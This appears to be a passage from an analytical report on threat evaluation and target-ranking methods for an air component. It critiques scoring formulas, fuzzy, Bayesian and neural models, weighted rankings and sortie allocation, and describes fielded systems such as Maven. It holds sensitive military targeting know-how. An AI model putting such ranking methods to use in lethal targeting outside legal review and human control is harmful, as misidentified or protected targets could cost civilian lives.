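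The literature usually divides threat into capability, which is the ability to do damage, and intent, which is the will to do it. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for the Australian defence department, adds proximity, which shows whether the object is close enough to use its weapons. Some researchers also use the term "opportunity" for the physical conditions that would let an attack go ahead, but others, including Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, use it for capability and intent combined. Two products that both score "opportunity" may therefore measure different things.

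In this literature, "intent" means the adversary's intent, not the commander's intent described earlier. The commander writes their intent down and can answer questions about it, but analysts have to infer the adversary's from clues such as heading, recent manoeuvres, and whether an aircraft has switched on the radar that guides its weapons. Roux and van Vuuren argue that this is hard to automate because the relevant evidence may be scattered over a wide area and a long time, it can take almost any form, and nobody has a good model of how a person's aims turn into actions.

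How great a threat an object poses also depends on what it threatens. In the river-line example, the mobile launcher is a serious threat to the port but no threat to a headquarters beyond its range. A warship's system can often ignore this because it is mainly protecting the ship. A ground-based air defence unit may have to protect several places far apart, so a single score for each aircraft does not show which place is in danger.

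Proximity is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose an aircraft flying in a straight line at 10 kilometres a minute will reach its closest point of approach, 20 kilometres from a ship, in six minutes. Hammond adds the two minutes the aircraft would need to turn there and fly straight at the ship, which gives a "time before hit" of eight minutes. The calculation assumes that the aircraft keeps its present course and speed until it turns, but a pilot planning an attack may change course or speed before then.

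### A score made by multiplying

The simplest way to score a threat is to multiply the chance that the staff have identified the object correctly, the chance that it can reach the defended place, the chance that it intends to attack, and the value of the place. In this invented example, object X threatens the port, which the staff value at 10, and object Y threatens an airfield, which they value at 5.

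| Object | Correctly identified | Able to reach | Intends to attack | Value defended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.80 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.16 |
| Y, after a second look | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.62 |

Y ranks first when an analyst puts the chance of correct identification at 0.6. If the analyst reviews the evidence and lowers that chance to 0.45, X ranks first, although neither aircraft has done anything different. The order changes at exactly 0.5. Few analysts could explain why they had chosen 0.55 over 0.45, so the ranking here depends on a distinction that people can't reliably make. Users can't see this on a screen that shows only "1. Y, 2. X".

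The formula also treats a misidentified object as harmless. If Y turns out to be another kind of armed aircraft, it may be just as dangerous as the kind the staff thought it was.

A deeper problem is that multiplying separate estimates gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, and here they are not. The staff gave Y a 0.9 chance of reaching the airfield and a 0.8 chance of attacking because they took it for a bomber. If it is an airliner, all three numbers are wrong. The same evidence is also often used to estimate several factors. Naeem and colleagues, for example, list speed and heading among the clues to both capability and intent.

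A small model in Hammond's report illustrates how large the error can be. In it, an object that is capable of attacking has a 70 percent chance of being hostile, and one that is not has a 20 percent chance. If an aircraft has a 30 percent chance of being capable, its overall chance of being hostile is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.35. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.35, which treats capability and hostility as independent, gives a chance of 0.105 that the aircraft is both. The correct figure is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, twice as high.

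The staff can avoid this by estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier factors hold. They would ask how likely Y is to attack if it is a bomber and can reach the airfield. If the estimates are sound, their product is the chance that all three factors hold. But if one team identifies aircraft and another judges intentions, each may supply a number without knowing what the other assumed.

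### How experienced officers judge aircraft

People don't seem to multiply anything when they judge threat. The US Navy began to study how its officers make these judgements after two disasters in the late 1980s. The crew of USS Stark failed to recognise an attacker, and the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarises interviews and experiments with air defence personnel who had averaged three and a half years at sea in such roles.

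The researchers found 18 cues that these people used, though someone assessing an aircraft typically used only 6 to 13. The six most important, in order, were where the aircraft had come from, its response to an electronic identification signal, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a civilian air route, and its radar emissions. Speed and distance, which appear in almost every published formula, were not among the six.

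The officers first guessed the type of aircraft, such as a commercial airliner. They associated that type with a template, which consisted of a set of cues, the values they expected for them and a starting level of threat. They then checked the cues in a fairly fixed order. The better the aircraft fitted the template, the lower they rated the threat.

Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that officers switched to a different template when a cue didn't fit. In about 36 percent of the cases with unexpected data, the officers explained the data in a way that fit their original guess. They could still change the threat rating, even if only one of the six main cues was unexpected. These single cues influenced the ratings more than the overall pattern of the evidence did, and looking at more cues did not lead to higher ratings.

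Explaining away an odd reading is often sensible, because instruments fail and pilots stray off course. But it can also lead a crew to hold on to a wrong first guess, and software that faithfully reproduces the officers' judgement will reproduce this tendency too.

### Expert rules

Liebhaber and Feher turned their findings into a program. It compares an aircraft's data with a template, starting with the six main cues, and checks the rest only if one of those six is unexpected. Each piece of data then moves the threat rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, up or down by an amount taken from experienced officers. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8.

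The researchers ran the program on data from an earlier experiment and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced officers. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, and the program disagreed with the officers no more than they disagreed with one another. The comparison probably covered only about ten aircraft, since a correlation of 0.71 across that many would give the reported significance level (p = 0.022). It also measured only agreement with the officers, so it doesn't show whether the program rated the aircraft correctly.

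Rules like these are the easiest kind of scoring to check, because a reviewer can see that speed added 1.8 and ask the officers why. The proposed display helps by listing every cue, with bars to show how far each raised or lowered the rating. The officers who commented on it preferred to see the rating as "high", "medium" or "low" because they thought a number implied more precision than the judgement had. However, an air component that feeds threat scores into a weighted ranking treats a difference of a few hundredths as real.

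Rules work badly when the facts are uncertain. Hammond points out that many combat systems rely on chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an aircraft answered the identification signal and whether it is following a flight plan. The sensor data behind the answers are often doubtful, but the program follows a single branch after each answer, as if the answer were certain.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic softens the boundaries in such rules. A fixed rule that counts anything within 100 kilometres as close treats an aircraft at 99 kilometres differently from one at 101. In a fuzzy system, an aircraft at 100 kilometres might be half "close" and half "medium". The program applies the rules for both, in proportion, and blends the results. The proportions describe how well each word fits a known distance. They are not probabilities, and they don't help if the radar has measured the distance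 wrongly.

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes a system that scores aircraft on range, speed, altitude, angle of approach, type and the adversary's intent, which allows 1,215 possible rules. Das wrote a small set from intuition and expert opinion, tuned them in simulation, and had the program interpolate the rest. Users also enter a "conflict level" from 0 for peace to 1 for full-scale war. This changes how the system classifies the adversary's intent, so raising it can give the same aircraft on the same course a higher score.

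*A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) makes the fuzzy system the first stage of a longer calculation. The second stage uses AHP, the method of paired comparisons described earlier, to set weights. The third, TOPSIS, ranks objects by how close each comes to an imaginary object with the best score on every criterion and how far it is from one with the worst.

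The published numbers are not very consistent. In the final calculation, the angle of approach has a weight of 0.38 and the adversary's intent only 0.0085, so intent hardly affects the result. Another table in the same paper gives intent a weight of 0.15, and the six weights in that table add up to only 0.86. The sample fuzzy rules label a single fighter a high threat and a tactical ballistic missile a medium one, but the final ranking puts the missile first and the fighter eighth out of nine.

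The data for setting the weights came from Das's fuzzy rules. Sahni and Das then compared the final rankings with the fuzzy system's output on a second set of data and report that the method "performs satisfactorily", without giving figures. They also simulated an attack on an airfield, in which fast, lethal aircraft nearby got higher priority than slower ones far away. This shows that the program follows its rules. A reviewer can read each rule, but has to trace a strange score through three stages to find its cause.

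### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network explicitly represents uncertainty and the dependence between factors. Its designers draw the factors as points and connect those that influence one another. For each factor, they fill in a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the factors that influence it. The program uses the rules of probability to update the probabilities of the factors as evidence arrives.

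Hammond's small model has three factors: capability, hostile intent and threat. The chance that the object is capable is 0.9. As before, the chance of hostile intent is 0.7 if it is capable and 0.2 if it isn't. An object that is both capable and hostile is certainly a threat, a hostile but incapable one has a 0.2 chance of being a threat, a capable but friendly one has a 0.1 chance, and one that is neither has no chance. The program adds up the four cases:

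0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661

A reviewer can trace how every part of this score was calculated. Of the 0.661, 0.63 comes from the case in which the object is both capable and hostile, so the 0.7 is the figure most worth disputing. It is also the hardest to justify. Hammond chose it to illustrate the method, and a real system would need evidence of how often capable aircraft in similar circumstances have turned out to be hostile. That evidence is hard to get because attacks are rare, armed forces keep the records secret, and an adversary may behave differently in the next war.

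One response is to represent ignorance explicitly in the model. A Bayesian network gives the same probability, 0.5, to "we have good evidence that the odds are even" and "we have no idea". *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, uses a related method, the evidential network, which represents the two differently. Suppose an officer is between 70 and 90 percent confident that an aircraft with its weapon-guiding radar on will fire. The network assigns 0.7 to "will fire" and 0.1 to "will not fire", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Someone must still supply the 70 and 90 percent figures. Hammond adapted this method for ships, and considers it more realistic than a Bayesian network but significantly harder mathematically. Hammond's report tests it on worked examples, including three extreme cases.

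### Learned models

A learned model is built from examples rather than from rules or probabilities written by its designers. The designers give a program many examples of objects with the correct threat score attached, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its own scores come close. The reliability of the model's scores therefore depends on where the scores in the examples came from.

In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) trained a neural network on 223 objects described by 26 criteria. They took the objects from tables in 56 published studies. Those studies had used different criteria, so only 1,552 of the 5,798 entries the network needed were available. They filled in the other 4,246, or 73 percent, with estimates based on similar objects.

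The researchers calculated the correct score by multiplying two other scores and taking the square root. The first was the score in the original study. The second was a weighted total of the 26 criteria, in which each weight reflected how often the studies had used that criterion. Distance got a weight of 0.133 because 49 studies used it, while whether the object had launched a missile got 0.008 because only three did. How often researchers use a criterion is a poor guide to how well it indicates danger, and distance may be popular partly because it is easy to obtain.

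On test objects that the network had not seen in training, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with these blended scores. That is a good result for imitating a formula, but it is little evidence that the network can judge real threats. The correlation may also overstate how well the network imitates the formula. The researchers filled in missing entries using objects with similar threat scores, so some information about the scores probably leaked into the network's inputs.

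The network's average squared error on the test objects was 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05. In the researchers' demonstration with five aircraft, a bomber ranked first with a score of 0.73. The other four scored 0.64, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.59. The gaps between these four are no larger than the typical error, so their order means very little.

Taşdemir and Atan describe neural networks as black boxes and acknowledge that they have not fully tested theirs on noisy, incomplete data in real time. A reviewer can change one input and see how the score changes, but cannot read the reasons for a score as they could from Liebhaber and Feher's bars. The researchers also asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target and averaged the answers, although the experts disagreed widely. With so much disagreement, the average may not represent any expert's view, and a network trained on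 it will produce a single score that does not show the disagreement.

### Who decides what the right answer is

None of these studies checked its scores against what real aircraft later did. The US Navy research used officers' ratings, Das and Sahni used their own rules and simulation, Hammond used worked examples, and Taşdemir and Atan used a mixture of other researchers' scores and their own. Naeem and colleagues tested their system on scenarios they had created. In an older example, *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms*, Tran, Jain and Abraham trained several kinds of model to advise on sending fighters to intercept an aircraft, starting from expert interviews and a table of 11 situations that they had scored from 0 to 10.

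Secrecy explains some of this. Roux and van Vuuren note that developers usually keep secret how such systems work, and armed forces may have better data than they publish. A high accuracy figure in this literature usually means that a program agrees with its developers or with the experts they consulted. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, proposed judging the methods by whether the defended places survive, which at least measures something a defender cares about. Whether a ranking holds up when conditions change is a separate question for testing.

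### From defending to attacking

Nearly all of these methods estimate how soon and how badly an approaching object could harm something. Ranking targets for attack is a different task, so an air component that wants to do it faces a further problem. According to Taşdemir and Atan, the criteria researchers use most are distance, speed, altitude, direction and type of target. The first four describe an object's position or movement relative to the defender.

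Any of the systems above would rank the supply depot behind the northern corps at or near the bottom, because it has no speed or heading, will never get closer to the port, and carries no weapons. The land component ranked it second because the corps may not be able to cross the river without it. The systems would also give low ranks to rail junctions, fuel stores and repair workshops, which may be vital to the enemy's campaign but pose no immediate threat.

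Similarly, the ranking in Sahni and Das puts an airborne early-warning aircraft, which carries a large radar and helps to direct other aircraft, last of the nine types. That is reasonable for someone defending a runway, since the aircraft will not bomb it. But a commander planning an air campaign might want to deal with it early, because the enemy's fighters would be less effective without it.

Defenders and attackers should also treat missing information differently. Taşdemir and Atan's model raises an object's score when little is known about it, so that defenders don't overlook it. This makes sense for a crew deciding which radar contact to examine next. If a headquarters used the same score to choose what to attack, the objects it understood least would move up the list, when target validation ought to hold them back.

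Even the experts' habits may not carry over to targets such as warehouses. The officers in the US Navy research judged aircraft already in flight, using cues such as civilian air routes and identification signals. A warehouse isn't expected to send identification signals, so their absence is no reason for suspicion. Analysts have to work out what the warehouse does for the enemy, and they may have days to do it.

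Threat scores can be useful to an air component. The command has airfields, tankers and a port to protect, and the mobile launcher threatens one of them. A score could help rank it against other launchers under the commander's first objective, as long as the staff don't count the same danger again when combining the criteria. For the depot, the staff need an estimate of how much its loss would delay the crossing, which no threat evaluation method provides.

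## Combining the scores into a ranked list

Once the staff have scored each target on each criterion, a program has to turn several numbers into one before it can sort the list. The commonest method is a weighted average, which specialists call the additive value formula:

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is the target's score on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is that criterion's weight, based on the commander's intent. The weights add up to 1. The program calculates *V* for every target and ranks the targets from highest to lowest. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, which helps when someone in the headquarters disputes the result. However, the ranking makes sense only under certain conditions.

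### What the formula assumes

A score has to measure how much a result is worth, and equal steps have to be worth the same anywhere on the scale, which is seldom true of raw measurements. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a crisis response service, where raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value out of 100, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Analysts therefore draw a curve that converts calls into value, and use that value in the formula. A similar curve would give no extra value to days of port closure beyond those needed to make the landing safe.

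The criteria must also be independent, in the sense that how much of one the commander would trade for another does not depend on a third. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, illustrates this with a trifle. A person's enjoyment of it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts will not show which trifle they prefer. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to take notice when someone answers a question about their preferences with "it depends".

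How much urgency should count often depends on a target's other scores. A target that will move within the hour needs a quick strike only if it is worth striking at all, but the formula gives equally urgent targets the same points for urgency, whether they are vital or trivial. One solution is to merge the criteria that interact, for instance by scoring how much of a target's contribution the force would lose by waiting for the next order. Another is to set a minimum contribution and drop every target below it before scoring urgency.

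The formula has no term for doubt either. A guess of 0.7 and a well-supported 0.7 have the same effect on the list.

### Why the checks come first

A legal check cannot be a term in the weighted sum, because high scores elsewhere could offset it, as in the proportionality example. Raising its weight does not solve this. If "lawful to attack" had a weight above 0.5, every protected building would rank below every lawful target but would still be on the list, and on a day with few lawful targets the cut line might fall below the protected buildings.

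An exclusion can rest on policy as well as law. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, Germany pointed out that the North Atlantic Council may put a place on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place would not always break the law. The reason for the listing matters to whoever has the authority to lift the protection, but until they do, the program has to exclude the place either way.

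A target's surroundings need checking too. The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) reports that, for the 1991 Gulf War, analysts compiled a list of historical, archaeological, economic, religious and politically sensitive sites in Iraq and Kuwait that forces could not attack. They also searched a six-mile area around each target on the master attack list for schools, hospitals and mosques, to identify targets that called for extreme care. A program that only compared a target's coordinates with the no-strike list would miss a school across the road.

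Checking eligibility after scoring causes other problems. The staff might draw the cut line at number 60, then have to redraw it when the checks remove eight entries, and somebody may already have begun planning a strike on one of the eight. An ineligible target can also change the order of the eligible ones if the program sets its scales from whatever is on the list. Filtering first also helps because, as *Multi-criteria analysis* notes, once every option meets the minimum requirements, the remaining criteria are usually independent in the way the formula requires.

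### Four targets and a change of intent

In this invented example, four targets have passed every check. The staff have scored them on contribution to the objective, threat and urgency, and the commander ranks the criteria in that order. SMARTER, which needs only the order of importance, gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Target A therefore scores 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.3 + 0.11 × 0.2, or 0.655. The last column shows the result if the commander ranks threat first and the objective second.

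| Target | Contribution | Threat | Urgency | Total, objective first | Total, threat first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.457 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.716 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.605 | 0.572 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.628 | 0.595 |

The order changes from A, D, C, B to B, D, C, A. If the force can engage only two targets, the change of intent replaces A with B. The commander may want this, even though nobody has learned anything new about either target.

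Air forces have long expected target values to shift during a war. The US Air Force's 1998 guide describes an annual analysis that valued every target relative to a tank platoon, which was worth 1. In its representative figures, an ammunition or weapons plant was worth 0.1 for the first ten days of a war, 0.2 for the next 20 days, and 20 from day 31 onward, presumably because a factory's output matters little in a short war.

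Changing the weights can also change the choice of target when their order of importance stays the same. With Commander B's direct weights from the Finnish experiment (0.50, 0.30 and 0.20), which still put the objective first, C leads at 0.63, followed by D at 0.59, A at 0.58 and B at 0.57. A drops to third because of how the commander was asked for the weights. D is in the top two under all three sets of weights, so it is the safest choice of the four, but a staff officer could not see this from any single list.

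### When the staff are unsure what a target is

Suppose the threat-first list is in use, and a new report leaves the staff only 60 percent certain of B's identity. A programmer might multiply B's score by 0.6, which lowers it to 0.43 and moves B from first place to last.

Giving B a low rank does not resolve the doubt about what it is. If the staff identified B correctly, the most important target on the list has dropped down it. If they did not, B may be a civilian object that nobody should attack, yet aircraft would still attack it on a day with room for four targets. The discount can also rank a doubtful object too high. An object with perfect scores and an equally doubtful identification would get 0.60. If it took B's place, it would head the list, just ahead of D at 0.595, because its importance would make up for the doubt about what it was.

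Multiplying a benefit by its probability is the standard way to handle uncertainty. It is reasonable when the size of the benefit is in doubt, such as when a strike on a confirmed depot has a 60 percent chance of delaying the corps. But when the target's identity is in doubt, the same calculation assumes that a strike on a misidentified target achieves nothing, when it might kill civilians.

B should be taken off the list and sent back for identification. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60*, staff keep looking at an unknown object in the "find" step of dynamic targeting and establish positive identification in the "fix" step, before anyone chooses how to attack. The law and the commander's rules determine how certain the identification must be.

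B's score can still help the staff decide where to send sensors. B would top the list under the threat-first weights if they confirmed its identity, so it deserves an early look. It would come last under the objective-first weights even with its identity confirmed, so a drone might be more useful elsewhere. Once the staff know what B is, they can restore its full score, give it new scores or remove it permanently.

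### Faults that change the order

Double counting can reverse a ranked list. Suppose somebody adds "danger to friendly aircraft" as a criterion for the objective-first list, and it gets the same scores and weight as threat because it measures the same thing. After the program rescales the weights to add to one, the order becomes B, D, C, A, with totals of 0.627, 0.622, 0.582 and 0.577. Putting threat first would have produced the same order, but the commander did not ask for that.

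Two criteria whose scores rise and fall together may be double counting, but are not necessarily. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a drug company that cares about both profit and unmet medical need, even though the two tend to go together. Its test is to imagine two options that differ only on the suspect criterion. If the commander has no preference between two targets that differ only in "danger to friendly aircraft", the staff should delete that criterion.

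The arbitrary number used to represent "more important" can also change the ranking. In a NASA study for a planned lunar space station, astronauts compared 20 features of the living quarters two at a time and recorded only which mattered more. The analysts entered 2 for "more important" and ran the AHP. Mazurek and Calvo repeated the calculation for six of the features in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025). With a 2, rubbish removal ranked third and a table fourth. With a 6, they swapped places, although the astronauts' answers were the same. The original comparisons had passed the usual consistency check, so that check does not detect this problem. When Mazurek and Calvo calculated the weights from geometric means instead, the two features tied whatever number they used.

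Dividing a subject more finely can have a similar effect. In one worked example, the US Air Force's 1998 guide gives three categories of aim 50, 30 and 20 points. It lists two items under each of the first two categories and three under the last, then multiplies each category's points by its share of the seven items. This gives the categories about 45, 27 and 27 percent of the total, so the third now equals the second. If the planner had split the third category into four items, it would have outweighed the second. Staff can check for this fault by merging or splitting items and seeing whether the priorities change.

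### When a new target reorders the old ones

In a rank reversal, adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. It can happen when a program rescales each criterion so that the worst target on the current list gets 0 and the best gets 1. With the objective-first weights, this rescaling gives the four targets scores of 0.61 for A, 0.52 for D, 0.45 for C and 0.33 for B.

Suppose target E is added to the list, scoring 0.1 for contribution, 0.3 for threat and 0.2 for urgency. No other target is worse than E on any criterion, so nobody would strike it first. But E extends the contribution scale from 0.4–0.9 to 0.1–0.9. This shrinks A's lead over D on that criterion from 0.40 to 0.25 of the scale, while the weight stays at 0.61. D now scores 0.613 and A 0.610, so if the force can attack only one target, adding E makes it attack D instead of A.

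As with the second pier at the port, the program has changed the scale but not the weight. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) shows how to avoid reversals in the AHP by linking the two. Here, the range has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, so multiplying the contribution weight by 1.6 would restore A's original lead over D. It is simpler to set the ends of each scale in advance and keep them when the list changes.

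Duplicates cause a related problem. When a method divides a fixed total among all the options, entering one target twice under different names splits its share and can put a close rival ahead of it. This could easily happen when four components nominate targets from their own records.

Specialists disagree about whether rank reversal is always a fault. Mazurek and Calvo recount that Thomas Saaty, who devised the AHP, argued with Luis Vargas that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision, whereas James Dyer objected that an irrelevant option should never affect a choice between two others. Both arguments have some merit in targeting. Finding a second depot changes the value of the first, but the staff should enter that connection explicitly, because a side effect of scaling can reorder the list even when the targets are unrelated. A tester can check for this by adding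 a worthless target, duplicating an existing one and deleting the lowest-ranked one, checking the order of the rest after each change.

### Near-ties and lists that keep moving

On the original objective-first list, A leads D by 0.027. If an analyst had scored A's contribution at 0.85 instead of 0.9, A's total would have fallen to 0.6245 and A would have ranked second.

The Government Analysis Function recommends sensitivity analysis, in which analysts set each uncertain input to its highest and lowest values, one at a time and then in combination, and check how the ranking changes. Only 0.05 separates A, D and C, so the display could then group them, and staff could choose between them on other grounds, such as the weather or which targets the available aircraft can reach.

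Near-ties also make a list unstable if the program recalculates it whenever data arrive. If successive reports put A's contribution at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90, A and D change places twice. Planners who have arranged tankers and escorts must then either redo their work or ignore the list, and those who learn to ignore it may miss a change that matters. A log of rank changes that no new fact explains would reveal the problem.

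The staff can update the list at fixed times, or have the program reorder targets only when the gap between their scores passes a threshold. Either method also delays genuine changes. The delay should not apply to the checks, because a target that turns out to be protected must be removed from the list at once.

### A good list is not a good plan

The example so far has assumed that every target takes the same effort. Suppose instead that the force has four sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft. Target X is worth 10 and needs all four, while targets Y and Z are worth 7 each and need two each. X is first on the list, so a planner working down from the top uses all four sorties on it and gains 10, although attacking Y and Z would have gained 14.

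Scores that are suitable for ranking targets may not be suitable for adding together. If target X is worth 10 and two other targets are worth 14 between them, the pair is the better choice. Subtracting 5 from each of the three values leaves the ranking unchanged, but X is now worth 5 and the pair only 4, so X looks better. The Government Analysis Function therefore requires anyone choosing a combination of options to use a scale on which zero means no value. Scores that a program has rescaled so that the worst target on the list gets zero are unsuitable for this.

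Planners can do better by ranking targets on value per sortie, which gives X 2.5 and the others 3.5 each. That shortcut can fail too. Suppose four sorties are available, and one target is worth 4 and needs one sortie, while another is worth 12 and needs all four. The planner takes the small target for its better ratio, and the three remaining sorties are too few for the large one. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable load into a limited space. Software can do better than the shortcut by comparing whole combinations of targets.

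Each extra sortie against the same target also tends to add less than the one before. In an example from the US Air Force's 1998 guide, planners divide 100 sorties between two targets. Sending 40 to the first and 60 to the second gains 100 points, while sending 80 to the first and 20 to the second gains only 75. Planners therefore need to know more than which target is more important to decide how many sorties to send to each.

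The general form of this puzzle is the weapon-target assignment problem. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes it as allocating missiles to enemy locations to do the most damage, when each missile has a known chance of destroying each target. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites a 1986 paper in which Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed that the problem is NP-complete. If each of 20 weapons can go to any of 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ possible assignments. Some problems with as many combinations have fast exact solutions, but for the general case of this one, researchers know of no method that always finds the best answer without the time required growing explosively as the problem gets larger.

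That result describes the worst case, so planning software can still be useful. Programs can solve many smaller problems exactly, and *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* gives an efficient way to come as close to the best answer as the user wishes when the number of targets is fixed. For large problems that change over time, researchers mostly look for good approximations. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) cites methods modelled on bee colonies, fish swarms and evolution. Naeem and colleagues complained in 2009 that most air defence systems still dealt with one target at a time, which works poorly when there are many. A buyer can ask a supplier how far a program's plans fall short of the best ones on test problems small enough to solve exactly.

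### Targets whose values depend on each other

Even an exact solution depends on the quality of the values used to compute it, and a list with one value per target leaves out the connections between targets. The US Air Force's 1998 guide illustrates these connections with a simplified power network. Removing one switching station has no effect because the current flows through another, but removing that other station cuts off 43 percent of the supply.

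Scoring targets separately can undervalue or overvalue them as a group. Suppose the northern corps has two depots, and destroying one is worth 1 but destroying both is worth 12. A program that scores them separately gives each a 1 and ranks both near the bottom. Now suppose the corps's only road crosses two bridges, and cutting either one is worth 8. Cutting both is worth only about 8, because cutting one already closes the road. The program ranks both bridges near the top and counts their combined value as 16, so the force uses sorties on the second bridge when it could have used them elsewhere.

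The staff cannot judge every connection, because a list of 86 targets contains 3,655 pairs, without counting groups of three. They have to concentrate on targets that belong to the same system. The Government Analysis Function warns that no method can represent all the complex relationships between options, so people still need to discuss them. The staff could enter the two depots as a single package worth 12 and list the sorties needed to strike both. The planners would then compare the package fairly with other targets, but the duty staff would also need to know that it was a package, because if they diverted half the aircraft to a missile launcher, the remaining strike would be worth 1.

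## What systems in use are known to do

Armed forces publish little about how their targeting software ranks targets. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems, warns that outsiders can hardly tell what part such software played in a particular attack. Most public knowledge comes from officials' speeches, company demonstrations and journalists' anonymous sources, and these sometimes conflict.

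The oldest fielded systems that must rank targets are defensive. In the 1980s the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically if an operator switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Such a system has to choose which missile to engage first, so it must rank threats in some way. It is harder to establish whether any fielded system ranks targets for attack according to a commander's priorities.

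### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. The project produced Maven Smart System (Maven), a map-based program for intelligence and targeting. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

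Maven combines drone video, radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces and civilians on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models look for objects in the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. The models can fail when conditions change. According to the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine, so American staff had to gather new images and have the models retrained overnight.

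Maven's users manage targets in what they call a target workbench. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object and sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. The user compares these by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says staff previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

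Palantir added large language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, one tool lets users analyse documents they upload, another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information, and a third lets users build functions without writing code. A former chief technology officer for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, suggest courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections.

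Anthropic's Claude supplied these abilities at first. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon told its suppliers to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. According to CSIS, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. The change was due by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon was also extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense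 One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. NATO said the software would support intelligence fusion, targeting and planning. NATO defines a target more broadly than the US does, so the software may have to handle entries that the US version would exclude, but NATO did not explain how in its announcement.

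### The evidence that Maven ranks targets

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that American forces had struck more than 5,500 targets and that AI tools had helped staff to sift data in seconds. He added that people would always decide what to shoot and when. Cooper did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, established from other sources that Central Command was using Maven with Claude, according to Manson's interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026).

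Official descriptions of Maven do not include target ranking. At a Palantir conference on 12 March, Stanley said that Maven could find the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generate courses of action. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike a target somebody has already chosen.

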